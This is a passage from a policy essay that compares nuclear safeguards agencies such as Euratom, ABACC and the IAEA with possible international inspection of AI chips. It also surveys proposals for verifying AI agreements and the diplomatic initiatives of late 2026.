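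Euratom is a close precedent for the chip trade. Its treaty requires the European Commission to check that member states keep any safeguards commitments the Community has made in an agreement with another country, such as a uranium supplier. European inspectors can therefore enforce a foreign supplier's conditions in Europe under European law. A regional agency could do the same with American conditions on chips if its members had agreed to them.

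### ABACC: two rivals inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil rejected the NPT in 1968, as Dunlap recounts in a dissertation on their nuclear rivalry. They resented a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons while restricting everyone else. According to Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge, both wanted independent nuclear programmes, and each suspected the other's might not be peaceful.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to ABACC, Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones to keep the results impartial. Each country provides about 50 inspectors, who are not permanent employees of the agency. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 they made about 167 inspections and visits to 76 facilities. They applied or replaced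 862 seals and used 39 cameras.

Inspectors who find a discrepancy report it to the agency's permanent staff, who follow it up with the national authority. If nobody can explain it, the case may go to a commission with two members from each country. It tells both governments about any breach, and the offender has to correct it. Neither government has a majority on the commission, so a serious dispute could end in deadlock.

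The IAEA provides an outside check on Argentina and Brazil. On 13 December 1991, the two countries and ABACC, their joint inspection agency, signed an agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material. The preamble to ABACC's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* says the countries "voluntarily requested" IAEA safeguards based on their own common system. They accepted inspections like those under the NPT before joining the treaty, which Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

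ABACC and the IAEA share much of their equipment. They have about forty common procedures for using it and plan purchases together, according to Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021) in *30 years of ABACC*. Each agency still has to reach its own conclusions.

Argentina and Brazil's experience with ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, suggests that states that refuse inspection under a treaty they consider unfair may still accept it from an agency they designed. It also helped that both countries had returned to civilian government in the 1980s and wanted better relations. Most published accounts of ABACC's success come from its own staff, but nobody has shown that either country diverted nuclear material under its supervision.

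### What chip inspectors could borrow

Several nuclear practices have a plausible equivalent for AI chips.

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| The state keeps accounts, and inspectors check them with their own measurements | The importing state keeps a register of serial numbers, and inspectors challenge chips from their own servers |
| Inspectors can seal a shipment before export and examine it when the buyer unpacks it | Inspectors seal boxed servers before export and record the serial numbers when the buyer unpacks them |
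| Sensitive designs stay on the state's premises | Workload records stay in the data centre, where inspectors read them if necessary |
| Two agencies share equipment and reach separate conclusions | Two agencies challenge the same chip and time its replies separately |

Seals would have been useful with Megaspeed's boxed chips, because an inspector could have seen whether anyone had opened a box.

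Two agencies could monitor the same chip more easily than they could share a camera. A chip's verification key is not secret, so several agencies can hold a copy. A Southeast Asian agency and BIS could each check the chips in Johor without relying on the other's measurements. Nvidia would still supply the original list of genuine chips, but if both agencies received the list when the chips were made, they would notice any change Nvidia made later.

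Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could set up such an agency and inspect each other's data centres. They compete for investment, so a Singaporean inspector would have little reason to overlook smuggling in Johor. But all four would suffer if Washington tightened its rules after a scandal, so they might be tempted to inspect each other leniently, which is an argument for a second layer of inspection, as in Europe. Brazil, the fifth country in the American licensing rule of November 2026, already has 35 years' experience of mutual inspection.

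The agency could be small. ABACC's inspections and visits in 2023 took 874 inspector-days, including travel and paperwork, or about five days for each inspection or visit. At that rate, visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects twice a year would take roughly 1,200 inspector-days, about 40 per cent more than ABACC used. The cost would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars investors are spending on the buildings.

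### Where chips differ from uranium

The IAEA's model agreement forbids nuclear inspectors to operate a plant or give orders to its staff, so they cannot switch a reactor off. If the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its Board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Euratom can go further and take away a company's nuclear material, but it has to send someone to collect it.

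With a renewable licence, chips would stop working if the agency failed to renew it. No nuclear inspectorate has had such a power, so although the precedents are good evidence that states will accept a neutral inspector, they give little reason to think states would let one hold a licence key. Inspection alone would pass the importers' third test, that no single state can shut down their chips, though the exporting state could still refuse further sales.

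If states did want an international agency to hold a licence key, they could borrow two protections from nuclear agreements. Under Euratom's rule on appeals, licences would renew automatically until a court had heard the importer's case. States could also use the IAEA's method of choosing arbitrators, in which each side names one and those two choose a third. If they can't agree within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint someone. The same procedure could choose the third keyholder in a threshold signature scheme that needs two of three. But states did not let these arbitrators review the IAEA Board's findings that it could not rule out diversion, and those may be the decisions states would most want a neutral party to examine.

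Chips are also far more numerous than nuclear plants, but only a sample needs checking. As with altered chips, about 300 random checks are enough to detect a 1 per cent loss with 95 per cent confidence, however large the data centre is. But 1 per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, more than the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule on Chinese customers begins to apply. Detecting a loss of 100 of those chips with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks, which is easy with remote challenges but slow by hand.

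Nuclear inspectors concentrate on a "significant quantity" of material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. An agreement on chips would need a similar figure, revised often because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last.

Rules for AI chips would need to change much faster than nuclear rules have. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, while Petrie and Aarne estimate that a leading AI chip remains useful for the most advanced work for only about three or four. The agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA took effect more than two years after it was signed, and a chip treaty that took as long could already miss the most important hardware. ABACC avoids some of this delay by keeping only basic principles in the treaty and letting its commission update the detailed procedures. Euratom relies on regulations, but it took two decades to replace the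 last one. The European Commission (2025) announced that the new version would apply from July 2025.

Inspectors would need the vendor's certificates to identify an AI chip with confidence, whereas they can identify plutonium from its radiation without the producer's help. Nvidia is the vendor for most advanced chips, and the US government could forbid it to help inspectors. Chip importers also have fewer alternatives than countries buying nuclear technology, which can turn to suppliers such as France, Russia and South Korea if they dislike another's terms. Chip importers therefore have less power to make the US government accept a neutral inspector.

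The biggest difference from IAEA inspections, which let a state prove that it has kept its own promise, is that an inspector in Johor would be enforcing an American rule meant to keep chips from China. China belongs to the IAEA and has a veto in the Security Council, and it would be unlikely to support a global agency with that task. A regional agency whose members had accepted American export controls as conditions of supply would therefore be better suited to enforcing them.

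A global agency would make more sense if the United States and China agreed to limits on AI that bound them both. The agency would have to inspect American data centres and Chinese ones running Huawei's chips, since China has refused many of Nvidia's.

### Proposals for an international AI verifier

Most recent research on verification is intended for a global agreement of this kind. The simplest proposal, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay there. This could start immediately if states let the inspectors in.

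Secret data centres would be harder to deal with. Developers are learning to spread a training run across many sites, so an offender might not need one large, conspicuous building. According to the proposal, tracking chips should therefore be more reliable than searching for data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could use the factories' production records to work out how many chips were missing, even if they didn't know where the chips were. Inspectors in Iraq had no comparable record of the material in the country's secret programme.

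*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses which chips an agreement would have to cover. States could set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power needed to break the agreement, and would then have to verify all computing above it. The threshold could be a total number of operations or a processing speed. The study covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement. It examines only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which most divide importing states from Washington.

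*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. An importer might like this mixture because the result would not depend entirely on a vendor's hardware. But nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, and the system would need protection against abuse by whoever ran it. The verifier could be a government agency or an international one, so the scheme allows for a neutral body but does not require one.

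None of these three proposals settles who would hold the keys. This would matter a great deal for an agency that could stop chips or approve their firmware, but little for one that only inspected chips and checked their replies, which it could do without a secret key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that any one of several major states could renew a licence, which would give the keys to governments. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how an international agency would guard such a key, which of its officials could use it, or how those officials would resist pressure from their own countries.

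### The diplomatic opening in late 2026

Governments are discussing international oversight of AI more seriously than before, but none of the current initiatives settles who would hold the keys to AI chips.

The United States and China would matter most to a global agency. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington's new licensing rule for AI chips took effect the same day. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how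 this will work. Outside inspectors could count chips, but they would find it very hard to check a promise about military decisions.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). One of the compact's four aims is to let independent experts check whether AI developers are managing the risks. Burnham has also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The announcement does not mention chips, but countries that accepted independent checks on models might find it easier to accept them on hardware.

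António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made the broadest proposal. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

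The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He said people trust technologies such as nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An agency that verified chips would fit his call, but so would one that only tested models.

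Participants in the Barbados summit made the more modest proposal that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. The members of a pool would have to decide who could enter the data centre, check the chips and approve new firmware. They could try out a joint inspectorate there without opening every data centre in their countries to it.
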